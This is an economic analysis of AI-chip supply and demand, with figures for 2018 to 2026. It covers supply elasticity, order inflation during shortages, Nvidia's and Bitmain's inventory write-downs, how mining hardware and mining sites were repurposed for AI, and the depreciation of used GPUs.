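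**Memory** per chip has risen sharply, as the jump from the H100 to the B300 showed, so $m$ grows over time. If each chip needed 50% more memory, doubling the memory supply would allow an output of 148 instead of 222. Epoch AI takes its market size from Micron, which put sales of stacked memory at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Sales grew 1.9-fold by value, but any rise in prices would make the growth in gigabytes smaller. TSMC makes the base layer of some stacks on its 3-nanometre process, so making more of that memory uses up some of the wafers that processors need.

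**Power** limits how many chips owners can run, so a shortage of it shows up later, as unused chips. Wei said in January that cloud companies had told him they began arranging power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was their bottleneck. But those plans would date from 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT, so they can hardly have been sized for present demand. The companies were also asking TSMC for more chips, which gave them a reason to play down other obstacles. By July, TSMC was checking the progress of data centres itself to make sure its chips would not end up in storage.

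In a power shortage, the installed base as measured by Epoch AI's total of chips sold would keep rising while the number of chips in use fell behind. The gap was already at least 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a forecaster should assume it will widen if data centres run late.

**Tools** could become the next constraint on factories. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it planned with its suppliers well in advance. In October it still expected to be ready but described equipment supply as tight. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, had announced its own expansion for 2028, according to an analyst on the July call. If a toolmaker takes two years to expand and the foundry did not order early, the toolmaker's delay adds to the foundry's.

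### Supply elasticity over a month, a year and three years

Supply elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity supplied for each 1% change in price over a stated period. AI chip makers are already expanding quickly, so it is more useful for a forecaster to estimate how much a price rise would increase output beyond what the makers had planned. The evidence is thin, and the ranges below are judgements based on a few cases.

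| Horizon | Elasticity of supply of new AI chips |
|---|---|
| One month | 0–0.1 |
| One year | 0.1–0.4 |
| Three years, if makers expect demand to last | 0.4–1.4 |
| Three years, if they do not | 0.1–0.4 |

Within a month, only stock and diverted chips can add to supply, because wafers take longer than that to process. Card makers shipped 7.1% more graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021 than in the quarter before. Soon afterwards, an RTX 3080 sold on eBay for 3.2 times its list price, or about 220% above it. Dividing the first increase by the second gives a supply elasticity of about 0.03, which is probably too high because some of the extra cards would have shipped anyway.

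Rented computing can respond much faster while some machines are idle. For example, the elasticity on vast.ai was about 1.7 during the Pearl boom. The one-month range applies once that spare capacity is used up.

PC Partner sold 11.5% more cards in 2021 than in 2020 at an average price 97.3% higher, which implies a one-year supply elasticity of about 0.12. If its shift towards expensive models accounted for half the price rise, the elasticity was about 0.24. Both estimates cover only one company, and some of its extra sales may have replaced competitors' sales, in which case the industry's response was smaller.

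The supply of AI chips may respond a little more to price, because packaging lines take less than a year to add. Packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025 instead of the planned 1.6-fold, ending the year about 17% above plan. TSMC added a similar 15–20% to its 28-nanometre capacity in 2017. If a 50% rise in the price of compute raised capacity 17% above plan, the elasticity would be about 0.34. The price rise is an assumption, since H100 rents were falling for much of 2025 and packaging makers were responding to orders.

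Reaching the top of the range also requires enough wafers and memory to fill the new packaging lines. If wafers are the limit, makers can increase supply only through diversion, conversion and small productivity gains, so the low end is more likely.

A new factory can open within three years, though it may not yet be running at full output. TSMC's 2026 budget allows a rough estimate of how much supply responds to price over that period. One-year rents for H100s rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, and TSMC raised the midpoint of its budget 15% between January and July 2026, from $54 billion to $62 billion. If capacity grew in proportion to spending, the elasticity would be about 0.4.

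The full 52% increase from 2025's $40.9 billion would give about 1.4. But TSMC had planned some of that increase before rents rose, and more expensive tools mean that each dollar buys fewer wafers. Both points favour the lower half of the range, as does Wei's schedule, which allows up to two more years before a new plant reaches full output. TSMC also relies more on customers' orders and product plans than on rents.

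How much supply responds over three years depends most on whether makers expect the demand to last. In 2018 TSMC had the money to expand for miners but chose not to, so miners could get only the supply that quick responses could provide, even if they were willing to wait longer. A forecast that applied a three-year elasticity from an ordinary upturn to mining would have wrongly predicted new factories.

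These ranges apply when prices are rising. When prices fall, a foundry that has already paid for its tools still has a strong incentive to use them. Ho described TSMC's policy in 2018 as seeking enough demand to fill its capacity at all times. Supply can therefore keep growing for a year or more after demand stops growing, as factories begun during the boom open.

The elasticities also measure the response of new chip output, so higher prices have a smaller proportional effect on the installed base. Suppose the base triples each year, so that new chips make up about two-thirds of it at the end of the year. If prices rise 50%, a one-year elasticity of 0.1 to 0.4 adds 5–20% to the year's output, which makes the installed base 3–13% larger than it would have been.

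## Allowing for over-ordering and cancelled orders

TSMC refused to build factories for miners in 2018 because it did not expect their orders to last. Forecasters need similar caution when reading order books, because orders grow faster than underlying demand during a shortage, and the excess stays hidden until demand falls.

### How a shortage inflates orders

Companies that hold stock in proportion to their sales have to order extra when sales rise, once to cover the higher sales and again to bring their stock up to the new level. Their supplier sees the larger order, treats it as a rise in its own sales and adds an extra amount of its own. If every company holds stock worth $s$ periods of sales, a change $\Delta_0$ in final demand becomes, after $n$ companies have passed it on,

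$$\Delta_n = \Delta_0 \times (1 + s)^n$$

Suppose shops buy from card makers, card makers buy from a chip designer, and the designer buys from a foundry. Each of the three buyers holds one period's sales in stock. Final demand rises 20%, from 100 to 120, then falls 20%, to 96.

| Period | Final demand | Shops order | Card makers order | Chip designer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
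| 2 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 260 |
| 3 | 96 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 96 | 96 | 120 | 64 |
| 5 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| 6 | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Orders to the foundry rise 160% and then stop completely, although final demand is only 4% lower than at the start. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Its size depends heavily on how much stock companies hold. If they held half a period's sales, the designer would order 168 in period 2 instead of 260.

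All the companies in this example order only what they need, but rationing gives them a reason to order more. Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips and shares them out in proportion to orders, and two customers need 60 each. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 120, it gets 67 and the other gets 33, so the other soon orders 120 as well. Orders now total 240 chips, though the customers need only 120. Once the supplier can make 120, each customer gets the 60 it needs and cancels the rest of its order, so half the order book disappears without any fall in final demand.

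### Nvidia's excess cards in 2018

Nvidia counts a gaming chip as sold when it ships to a card maker or distributor, so cards that pile up further down the supply chain do not appear in its inventory. In November 2018, Kress told investors that distributors and shops still held too many mid-range cards from the Pascal generation, which included the GTX 1060 that miners had favoured. Nvidia planned to ship almost no more of these chips that quarter and expected the excess stock to take one or two quarters to sell.

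Nvidia took a $57 million charge that quarter for older chips and components, which it linked to the collapse in demand from miners. It took another $128 million charge the next quarter, mostly for surplus memory. The lost sales were much larger. Gaming revenue fell 46%, from $1.76 billion in August to October 2018 to $954 million in the following three months. Nvidia also blamed part of the drop on a weak Chinese economy and disappointing sales of its new high-end cards.

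Kress expected the channel to be back to normal by the end of April 2019, within the original estimate. But gaming revenue for February to April was $1.06 billion, 39% below the mining-inflated figure of a year earlier. A forecaster who allowed two quarters for clearing stock and then assumed sales would return to their 2018 level would have been badly wrong, because miners had made some of the 2018 purchases.

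### Nvidia's write-downs in 2022

Four years later the charges were more than ten times as large. Nvidia took charges of $1.34 billion in the quarter to July 2022, mainly for inventory and purchases it had already committed to, and $702 million in the quarter to October. Gaming revenue dropped from $3.62 billion to $2.04 billion and then to $1.57 billion as Nvidia deliberately shipped less than shops were selling.

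The end of Ethereum mining was only part of the cause. Nvidia attributed most of the October charge to weaker demand for data-centre chips in China, and PC sales were also falling after the pandemic. The research firm IDC counted 16.5% fewer PCs shipped in 2022 than in 2021, and AMD's revenue from PC processors, which ether miners had no reason to buy in bulk, fell 40% in the third quarter.

Kress said that Nvidia could not work out how much of the decline in gaming revenue came from miners, but a rough range can be calculated. Gaming revenue was $3.06 billion in May to July 2021 and $2.04 billion a year later. If miners had accounted for 10% of the earlier figure and then bought nothing, their exit would explain $0.3 billion of the $1 billion decline, and sales to everyone else would have fallen 26%. If their share had been 20%, their exit would explain $0.6 billion, and other sales would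 have fallen 17%. Weak PC demand would have reduced gaming revenue even if miners had kept buying, but their exit made the decline considerably worse.

### Bitmain's stock and its failed chips

Bitmain dealt more directly with the foundry than Nvidia's card makers did, and it took more of the risk. Its September 2018 Hong Kong listing documents describe advance payments to TSMC for wafers and an inventory of more than $1 billion. When a customer pays in advance, the foundry keeps the money if demand disappears. That helps explain why the mining crash lowered TSMC's sales forecast but left its customers with the write-downs.

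Bitmain made provisions of $240.4 million against its inventory for 2017 and $252.7 million for the first half of 2018. Failed chips explain the 2017 provision better than weak demand does, because bitcoin reached a record price that December. Bitmain had launched the Antminer S9 in 2016, and several later designs failed before it sold a more advanced successor in November 2018.

Failed designs and falling demand are both plausible causes of the 2018 provisions, since bitcoin lost more than half its value between January and June. Bitmain's provisions were 9.5% of its revenue of about $2.5 billion in 2017, and 8.9% of its revenue of about $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018. If failed designs cost the same share of revenue in both periods, they would explain all of the 2018 provisions. That assumption is probably too strong, but the provisions alone are poor evidence of a bust. Bitcoin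 kept falling after June 2018, and Bitmain let its listing application lapse in March 2019.

### Nvidia's commitments for AI chips

Nvidia now plays Bitmain's role on a much larger scale. The table shows the purchases Nvidia has promised to make from suppliers, next to its cost of revenue (what it spent on the products it sold that quarter).

| End of quarter | Supply commitments (billions of dollars) | Cost of revenue (billions of dollars) | Commitments in quarters of cost |
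|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 20.5 | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 29.2 | 13.4 |

Nvidia's commitments rose almost eightfold while its revenue doubled. Nvidia changed its label for total commitments slightly during the year, so the early figures may not be exactly comparable with the later ones. The first figure comes from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's financial commentary. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives $95.2 billion for January 2026, and its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives the April and July figures. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the newest figure.

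Most of the increase in Nvidia's supply commitments between April and July came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to a report from the Korean news agency Yonhap (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*). Nvidia has therefore reserved supplies of one of the two inputs that limited AI chip output in 2025.

The contracts also run for longer than chip orders usually do, so the eightfold rise exaggerates the growth in yearly purchases. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion fell due between July 2026 and January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year and $88 billion in the one after that. Nvidia's cost of revenue was running at about $96 billion a year in July, and memory is only part of that cost. If memory were half, current sales would use about $48 billion of it a year, and Nvidia would need considerable growth in sales, or more memory in each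 chip, to use the amounts it has promised to buy.

A large commitment from Nvidia is good evidence that memory makers will produce the memory. It is much weaker evidence of final demand because Nvidia, like the chip designer in the example, is in the middle of the supply chain, and its commitments include its own allowance for growth.

### How much of the order book could vanish

Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that Nvidia expects its production to fall about $100 billion short of customers' needs next year, and that Kress said annual revenue could double if supply allowed. These estimates draw on what customers ask for, and a shortage inflates those requests.

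Orders beyond what factories can make add nothing to supply, so cancelling them takes nothing away. If $K$ is what suppliers can produce, $O$ the orders and $d$ the fraction of orders that customers would drop, shipments are

$$Q = \min\left(K,\ O \times (1 - d)\right)$$

Nvidia will earn about $424 billion in the fiscal year to January 2027 if it meets its latest forecast. Doubling that gives orders of roughly $850 billion and, after the $100 billion shortfall, supply of about $750 billion. Customers could then cancel 12% of their orders before shipments fell. Shipments would be 9% below capacity if customers cancelled 20%, and about 21% below if they cancelled 30%. These figures are approximate, since Kress was speaking in August, and Shilov reports that Nvidia raised its forecast in November for the next fiscal year. They still suggest that a forecast should be built from factory capacity,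 with a reported backlog treated as a cushion against cancellations and never as additional supply.

### Who would pay for a cut

In 2018, miners, shops, card makers and Nvidia shared the losses from cancelled demand. Under the 2026 contracts, Nvidia would bear a larger share. Its quarterly report for the three months to July 2026 describes several arrangements that would cost it money if AI demand fell.

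| Arrangement | Size | If demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases from suppliers | $279 billion in July, $390 billion in October | Nvidia pays, unless it can cancel or postpone before placing firm orders |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion, typically over six years | Nvidia buys the computing capacity that the clouds cannot sell |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's data-centre leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion, starting in fiscal 2029 | Nvidia covers defined parts of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaults |
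| Unpaid customer bills | $63.1 billion | Customers owe the money, and Nvidia loses what they cannot pay |

Some supplier agreements allow changes before Nvidia places a firm order, sometimes at a cost, but Nvidia warns investors that it "may be unable to reduce these commitments". Where it can reduce them, the memory makers bear the loss because they would have added capacity for sales they didn't make.

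As of July, Nvidia held $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers, about 1% of what it had promised its own suppliers. Bitmain had to pay TSMC before it received any wafers, whereas some of Nvidia's financially strongest customers may pay between 90 days and a year after delivery.

The agreements with AI cloud companies matter most for counting demand. Under them, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity that other customers do not want. The chips ship and enter the installed base whether or not those customers appear, so the agreements do not affect hardware forecasts at first. But the sale is no longer evidence that an independent buyer expects to find users for the chips, and if users do not appear, the cloud company has less reason to place another order.

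Nvidia has already absorbed one sudden loss of demand for AI chips, when US export controls blocked the H20 in April 2025. It took a $4.5 billion charge, of which $1.9 billion was for finished and unfinished stock and most of the rest was for components it had agreed to buy. Writing off one-fifth of its October 2026 commitments would cost $78 billion, more than its net income of $65.3 billion that quarter. Memory keeps some resale value, so the actual loss would be lower unless a general AI slump had also flooded the memory market.

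### Orders after the share-price fall of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply on 5 November 2026, but the newest accounts are nearly useless for judging whether chip orders fell too. NVIDIA reported on 17 November that revenue had risen 20% from the previous quarter, to $115.8 billion, but the reported quarter ended on 25 October. The $111 billion increase in supply commitments also predates the fall in shares.

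Only the forecast for the next quarter came afterwards. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, reports it as $130 billion, which would be growth of 12%. The quarter will have 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

The forecast implies a sharp slowdown but probably exaggerates it. Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and beat that by 7%. If it beats the new forecast by as much, weekly revenue will grow about 12%, still short of the previous quarter's 20%. A shortage of parts would explain slower growth as well as weaker demand would. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, gives the forecast a 3% margin of error, up from 2% for the last one, so management may be a little less certain of the outcome.

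None of this is evidence that customers had cancelled orders by mid-November. Cancellations would probably not show up that soon anyway, because a company that loses access to finance can still take delivery of chips it has already paid for or borrowed against. The first accounts that mostly cover the period after the fall will be for the quarter ending on 31 January 2027.

It makes sense to examine the financially weaker buyers first. AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, which was 44% of the total and nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia says many AI cloud companies are growing faster than their balance sheets can support. A fall in share prices makes it harder for such companies to raise money, while the largest cloud companies can keep buying out of their profits.

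### Warning signs to track

**Days of inventory** measures how long a company's stock would last at the current rate of sales. For a 13-week quarter, it equals inventory divided by cost of revenue, times 91. The figures below come from Nvidia's accounts.

| End of quarter | Days of inventory |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | 65 |
| July 2018 | 86 |
| October 2018 | 102 |
| January 2019 | 144 |
| January 2023 | 212 |
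| October 2025 | 119 |
| April 2026 | 115 |
| July 2026 | 119 |

The rise to 86 days of inventory was public in August 2018, three months before Nvidia disclosed the excess in the channel. It was a useful warning, though Nvidia was about to launch new products, and companies also build up stock before a launch. The ratio is less useful late in a bust. Between October 2018 and January 2019, inventory grew only 11%, and most of the rise in days of inventory came from falling sales.

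High inventory can be a misleading sign of a glut in AI chips. In January 2023 Nvidia held 212 days of stock, mainly because of the slump in gaming and slower data-centre sales, but within months AI developers were competing for H100s. A company-wide figure mixes products whose markets can move in opposite directions. Nvidia's days of stock have been nearly flat since late 2025, so they give no sign of a glut.

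Nvidia's purchase commitments are harder to interpret, but they cover goods that have not yet arrived. A fall in the total would be ambiguous, because commitments also shrink as Nvidia receives the memory it ordered. The yearly schedule is more informative. If $20 billion moved to a later fiscal year while the total stayed the same, Nvidia would be postponing purchases. Charges for purchases it no longer needs are more direct evidence of over-ordering. These were about $300 million in the quarter to April 2026 and $201 million in the quarter to July, compared with about $3 billion in the quarter of the H20 ban.

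Forecasters can also check how long customers take to pay. Nvidia's customers took an average of 53 days in October 2025, 45 days in April 2026 and 60 days in July. Nvidia attributes the latest rise to longer payment terms for large customers with good credit, and that may be the whole explanation. If payment times kept lengthening while sales to financially weaker AI cloud companies grew, it would seem more likely that Nvidia was financing purchases its customers could not otherwise afford.

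Secondary-market listings can give an earlier signal than company accounts. Miners were selling used RTX 3080s below the list price by June 2022, but Nvidia did not announce its write-downs until August. For AI chips, the closest equivalents are the number of H100s available to rent by the hour and the share of machines in use. The ten H100 offers that Basu found on vast.ai in May 2026 are a convenient baseline. Large owners are likely to sublet spare capacity privately before they list it on an open marketplace, so a forecaster should also follow rents on one-year contracts. A steady fall in those rents, with no new chip generation to explain it, would be more worrying than a rise in marketplace listings.

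## Counting the hardware left after a bust

Cancelled orders reduce the number of new chips, but customers still have the chips already delivered, and a forecaster has to decide how many of those to keep counting. An owner will run a chip only while it earns more than its electricity, space and upkeep cost. Equipment that works but cannot earn that much in its original use is stranded, though it may have another use.

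The Merge ended all Ethereum mining on one day in September 2022. Other coins' hashrates are public too, so researchers could see how much of the hardware switched to mining those coins.

### Where Ethereum's miners went

Kiffer and colleagues examined the 100 largest proof-of-work coins and kept those whose hashrate visibly jumped around the Merge. They added EthereumPoW and Ethereum Fair, two copies of Ethereum that continued to use mining.

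A guess at one coin's puzzle can take much more work than a guess at another's, so the hashrates cannot simply be added up. The researchers took 12 popular mining cards and compared each card's speed on every puzzle with its speed on Ethereum's. If a coin's hashrate rose by $\Delta H$, and a card runs that coin's puzzle $f$ times as fast as Ethereum's, the amount of Ethereum hashrate that moved is

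$$\frac{\Delta H}{f}$$

The hashrate of the coin Ergo, for example, rose from 26 to 149 terahashes per second. The median card ran Ergo's puzzle 1.94 times as fast as Ethereum's, so about 64 terahashes per second of Ethereum hashrate had moved to Ergo. The best-suited card ran it 2.45 times as fast, and that ratio gives 50. Kiffer and colleagues used the best-suited card for each coin, so their totals are minimums.

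By that measure, at least 358 of Ethereum's 874 terahashes, or 41%, moved to other coins at the peak. Using the median card instead gives 48%. Nearly two-thirds of the hashrate that moved went to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with almost the same puzzle. The spike lasted a few days, and by March 2023 the lower estimate of the extra hashrate on the main coins had fallen to 12% of Ethereum's old total.

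Most miners left because the other coins paid so little. In March 2023 the coins that had absorbed Ethereum's miners had about a fifth of Ethereum's former hashrate and paid 87.7% less for each unit of it, so together they paid miners about 2.5% of what Ethereum had. A card that had earned $1.50 a day would have earned 18 cents. If it drew 150 watts, its owner would have needed electricity at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour or less to break even. Some kept mining anyway because they were betting on a coin's price, wanted the heat or believed in the cause.

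The 12% is the share still mining, so it excludes any working card that went to a gamer or to someone renting it out for AI. It is also measured against Ethereum's hashrate on the eve of the Merge, which was already 18.6%, or about 200 terahashes per second, below its record of a few months before. Against that record, the share still mining in March 2023 was about 10%.

### Cards that sold and cards that did not

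Owners of ordinary graphics cards could sell them to gamers, at a loss that depended on what they had paid. In June 2022, sellers were asking $523 for a used RTX 3080. At that price, someone who had bought the card at list price could recover 75% of the cost, while someone who had paid the eBay average of April 2021 could recover 23%. Cards sold to gamers stayed in use but added nothing to the supply of AI compute.

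A Bitcoin ASIC has no buyers except other miners. If its owner unplugs it, it is either sold to a miner with cheaper electricity or scrapped, and it adds nothing to AI compute either way.

Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards fell between these extremes. Xing estimated how many Nvidia sold by splitting its $550 million of CMP revenue in fiscal 2022 among the five models in three different ways, which gave totals from 463,000 to 640,000 cards. The true number was probably higher, because Xing divided the revenue by market prices, and Nvidia received less than the market price for each card.

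Xing then tested the best of them, the CMP 170HX, which shares its core architecture with the A100. Nvidia had kept the memory fast but cut nearly everything else. The card has 8 gigabytes of memory, a fifth of the smaller A100's. In 32-bit arithmetic it ran at 0.39 trillion operations a second (teraflops), about a thirty-second of its theoretical speed. The restriction affects an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. When Xing recompiled the test programs to avoid that instruction, the card reached 6.2 teraflops, half its theoretical speed.

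At 16-bit precision, which AI software uses heavily, the card reached about 50 teraflops in two benchmarks but only 6.3 in PyTorch, a common AI software framework. Xing also ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The card processed prompts at 14–45% of the speed expected from the A100's results and generated text at 39–78%. It could be useful to a hobbyist willing to rewrite software. Even in theory, all the CMP cards in Xing's estimates together had only as much 16-bit computing power as about 10,000 H100s.

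### Ethereum's cards in H100-equivalents

The graphics cards look much more impressive in total. Suppose Ethereum's 874 terahashes came from 15 million cards of about 60 megahashes each, the top of the range that fits the hashrate best, and that each could do 20 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 990 at that precision, half its 8-bit figure. The cards' nominal power was therefore

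$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000 \times 20}{990} \approx 300{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

Dean's figures imply that the world's AI chips came to about 2 million H100e at the end of 2022, so the miners' cards would have added 15%. The increase could be larger, because the 20 teraflops covers only a card's general-purpose cores. Nvidia's RTX 30 cards also have tensor cores, which do matrix arithmetic about four times as fast. If all the miners' cards had tensor cores, they would total about 1.2 million H100e.

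Hardly any of the leftover mining hardware could train a large model, and the first obstacle is its limited memory. The common mining cards had about 8 gigabytes each, compared with 80 for an H100. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,100 gigabytes. That would fill 14 H100s or 140 mining cards, not counting the memory needed for the data being processed.

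Those 140 cards would then have to exchange results constantly. Guessing hashes requires almost no communication, so miners had no reason to pay for fast connections. The CMP 170HX's link carries about 1 gigabyte a second, while H100s in the same server exchange data at up to 900. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an AI cluster from used data-centre GPUs and found that running a 70-billion-parameter model needed 3.125 gigabytes a second between cards, even after they had redesigned the software to send as little as possible. Training needs more, because corrections also have to travel back through the model.

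The value of old mining cards for AI depends less on their power use than on which jobs they can run. It takes about 50 of them to match one H100 on paper, and at 220 watts each they draw 11 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 50 cards use $26 of electricity a day. An H100 on a one-year contract rented for $56 a day in March 2026, so the cards could cover their electricity if customers would pay as much for them as for an H100. Customers won't, because 50 small cards with slow links cannot do most of the jobs they rent an H100 for.

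The cards were also scattered among bedrooms, garages and warehouses in many countries, and some belonged to gamers who mined only at night. Even companies with many GPUs in one place found it hard to switch to other computing work. Hut 8 and HIVE, two large mining firms, offered theirs for AI and scientific computing after the Merge, and both reported major losses, though 2022 was a bad year for the whole mining business. CoreWeave, which had mined ether, became a large AI cloud company, but it used data-centre GPUs to do so.

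People did use some of the cards for AI, such as generating images or running small models, and were still renting out RTX 3090s by the hour in 2026. If a tenth of the 300,000 H100e had been used this way, it would have added 1.5% to the AI compute of 2022. The same tenth would have equaled 0.15% of the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### Mining sites as AI data centres

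Miners' power connections have turned out to be worth more to AI developers than their chips. Getting a large grid connection can take years, and Bitcoin miners already had theirs. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) totals the contracts that listed miners had announced since June 2024 for AI and similar computing. The research firm Bernstein put the total higher, at more than $150 billion for over 20 deals covering about 7.5 gigawatts of gross power, according to Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026). The gigawatts are more useful to a forecaster because the dollar totals add up rents over terms of five to 25 years. Miners are still signing leases, including one worth $7.2 billion that Hut 8 added in December 2026, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026).

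Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026), from an investment firm that may own shares in these companies, estimated that about 25% had been delivered by June and forecast that this share would fall as new contracts outpaced construction. Core Scientific, one of the earliest to convert, is further along. It was billing customers for 243 megawatts in its first-quarter report (Core Scientific, 2026), and by mid-July for 437 of the roughly 1,100 it had leased. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) gives 485 megawatts for the third quarter. The company will stop mining by 31 December, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026).

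A gigawatt of mining capacity converts to less than a gigawatt of AI chips. A manager at Northern Data, which itself moved from mining to AI, told the trade magazine DCD that a 55-megawatt mining site would provide "half of that, if not less" as a high-standard data centre, because cooling and backup equipment take up land and power. Larger sites can do better. The Block's *Hut 8 fully commercializes 1 GW Texas AI campus* (2026) reports that the one-gigawatt campus has a contracted capacity of 704 megawatts.

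These two cases allow a rough conversion from power to chips. If 50% to 70% of the 7.5 gigawatts reaches the servers, they will get 3.8 to 5.3 gigawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so the sites could power 3 to 4 million H100s, or more H100e if the tenants install newer chips. That is at least ten times the 300,000 H100e that Ethereum's cards amounted to on paper. But because the sites supply no chips, they increase the number in use only if chips would otherwise sit in storage for lack of power.

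Much of the work is also new construction. A miner can shut down within minutes when electricity becomes expensive, and many mining buildings are little more than sheds. An AI tenant typically expects 99.99% availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, and charges penalties for more, so the operator has to add chillers, batteries and generators. VanEck estimates that converting an existing mining site costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, while building from scratch costs $10 million to $12 million. Three of the four large leases that Bizouati-Kennedy describes from the summer of 2026 involve substantial new construction, so not all of the 7.5 gigawatts is a legacy of mining.

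The leased capacity will arrive later than the signing announcements might suggest. TeraWulf's lease to Anthropic, for about 401 megawatts, starts in the second half of 2027 and reaches full size in early 2028. Core Scientific expects to deliver about half of the 530 megawatts it has leased to AMD in 2027 and the rest by the end of 2028. TeraWulf has also raised its cost estimate for its New York campus from $8.6 million to $9.1 million per megawatt, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. In July New York's governor paused new permits for data centres above 50 megawatts for a year, though TeraWulf expects no delay to its projects there. VanEck estimates that the companies are about $50 billion short of the money they need in the near term.

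Miners have also been switching off machines that could still be profitable. TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) reports that miners unplugged machines in earlier downturns because mining lost money, but that many did so in 2026 because AI tenants paid better. Revenue per megawatt-hour partly supports this. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) estimated a median of about $175 for renting powered space to AI companies, $179 for mining with Bitmain's newest machine and $113 for mining with the older S21 Pro. If electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, a miner keeps $129 with the newest machine and $63 with the S21 Pro. A landlord whose tenant pays for the electricity keeps most of the $175 and has a contract that lasts for years.

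Bitcoin's hashrate in early August was about 17% below its October 2025 peak. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) puts more weight on falling coin prices and rising energy costs than on miners' move into AI, though the two explanations are hard to separate. A forecaster can't treat all of the freed power as available for AI, because some of the machines that stopped were losing money in places no AI tenant wants.

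### How long AI chips last

AI chips can fail, but most leave their first owner for economic reasons. Cao and colleagues estimate that chips are usually retired about three years after delivery, in line with warranties. Most retired chips still work. The team built a cluster from 128 used V100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2018, and ran it for a year. They tested the cards first, discarded unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra as spares. Even at an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, 81% of chips would still work after four years and 66% after eight.

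Obsolescence reduces a chip's value much faster. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 in March 2026. By then, rebuilding the cluster, including its second-hand servers, would have cost $22,000, while a new server with eight of Nvidia's B200s cost $600,000. The cluster's 128 V100s are rated at about nine-tenths of that server's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. But the speeds per dollar that Cao and colleagues report imply that the V100s generated text at about 44% of the server's rate when running an 8-billion-parameter model, and only about 4% when running a 70-billion-parameter one. Measuring an installed base in H100e therefore overstates what its oldest chips can do with large models.

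The V100s also use far more electricity. On a grid with average emissions, they caused about four times as much carbon pollution per token (a word or piece of a word) with the smaller model, and over 40 times as much with the larger. Cao and colleagues concluded that such a cluster makes economic sense only where electricity is cheap.

A used chip's price depends on more than its age. In May 2024, six years after the V100's launch, the team bought V100s for $215 each, 2% of the original price. In March 2026, when the A100 was almost six years old, its used price was $1,900, 16% of the original $12,000. (Another table in the study lists $5,800, perhaps for a different version.) By then, AI developers were competing for nearly any usable chip, and the A100 has more memory than the V100.

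Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to each chip's prices,

$$P(t) = P_0 \times e^{-(t/\tau)^{\beta}}$$

where $P_0$ is the launch price, $t$ the age in months, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ set when and how sharply the price falls. They report an almost perfect fit, but the curves should not be used for forecasting. The V100 curve ($\tau = 48.3$, $\beta = 2.43$) gives $715 for May 2024, more than three times what the team paid, though a bulk purchase would have been cheaper than the eBay listings behind the curve. The A100 curve ($\tau = 61.7$, $\beta = 4.66$) implies that the chip will sell for about $10 in March 2028.

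### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life in their accounts, and critics think many of them assume too long a life. A $30,000 H100 costs $10,000 a year over three years but $5,000 a year over six, so a longer schedule raises reported profits for as long as the company keeps buying. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of understating depreciation this way, by what he estimated would be $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. The companies disagree about how long servers last. At the start of 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon, citing the pace of AI development, shortened it from six years to five for some of its servers.

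Resale prices in early 2026 supported the longer depreciation schedules. Cao and colleagues put the price of a used H100 at $18,500. A company that bought one for $30,000 in early 2023 and depreciated it over six years would have had a book value of about $15,000, so it could have sold the chip for more than that. On a three-year schedule, the book value would have been zero. But these prices come from a shortage, and they would drop if several large owners sold at once.

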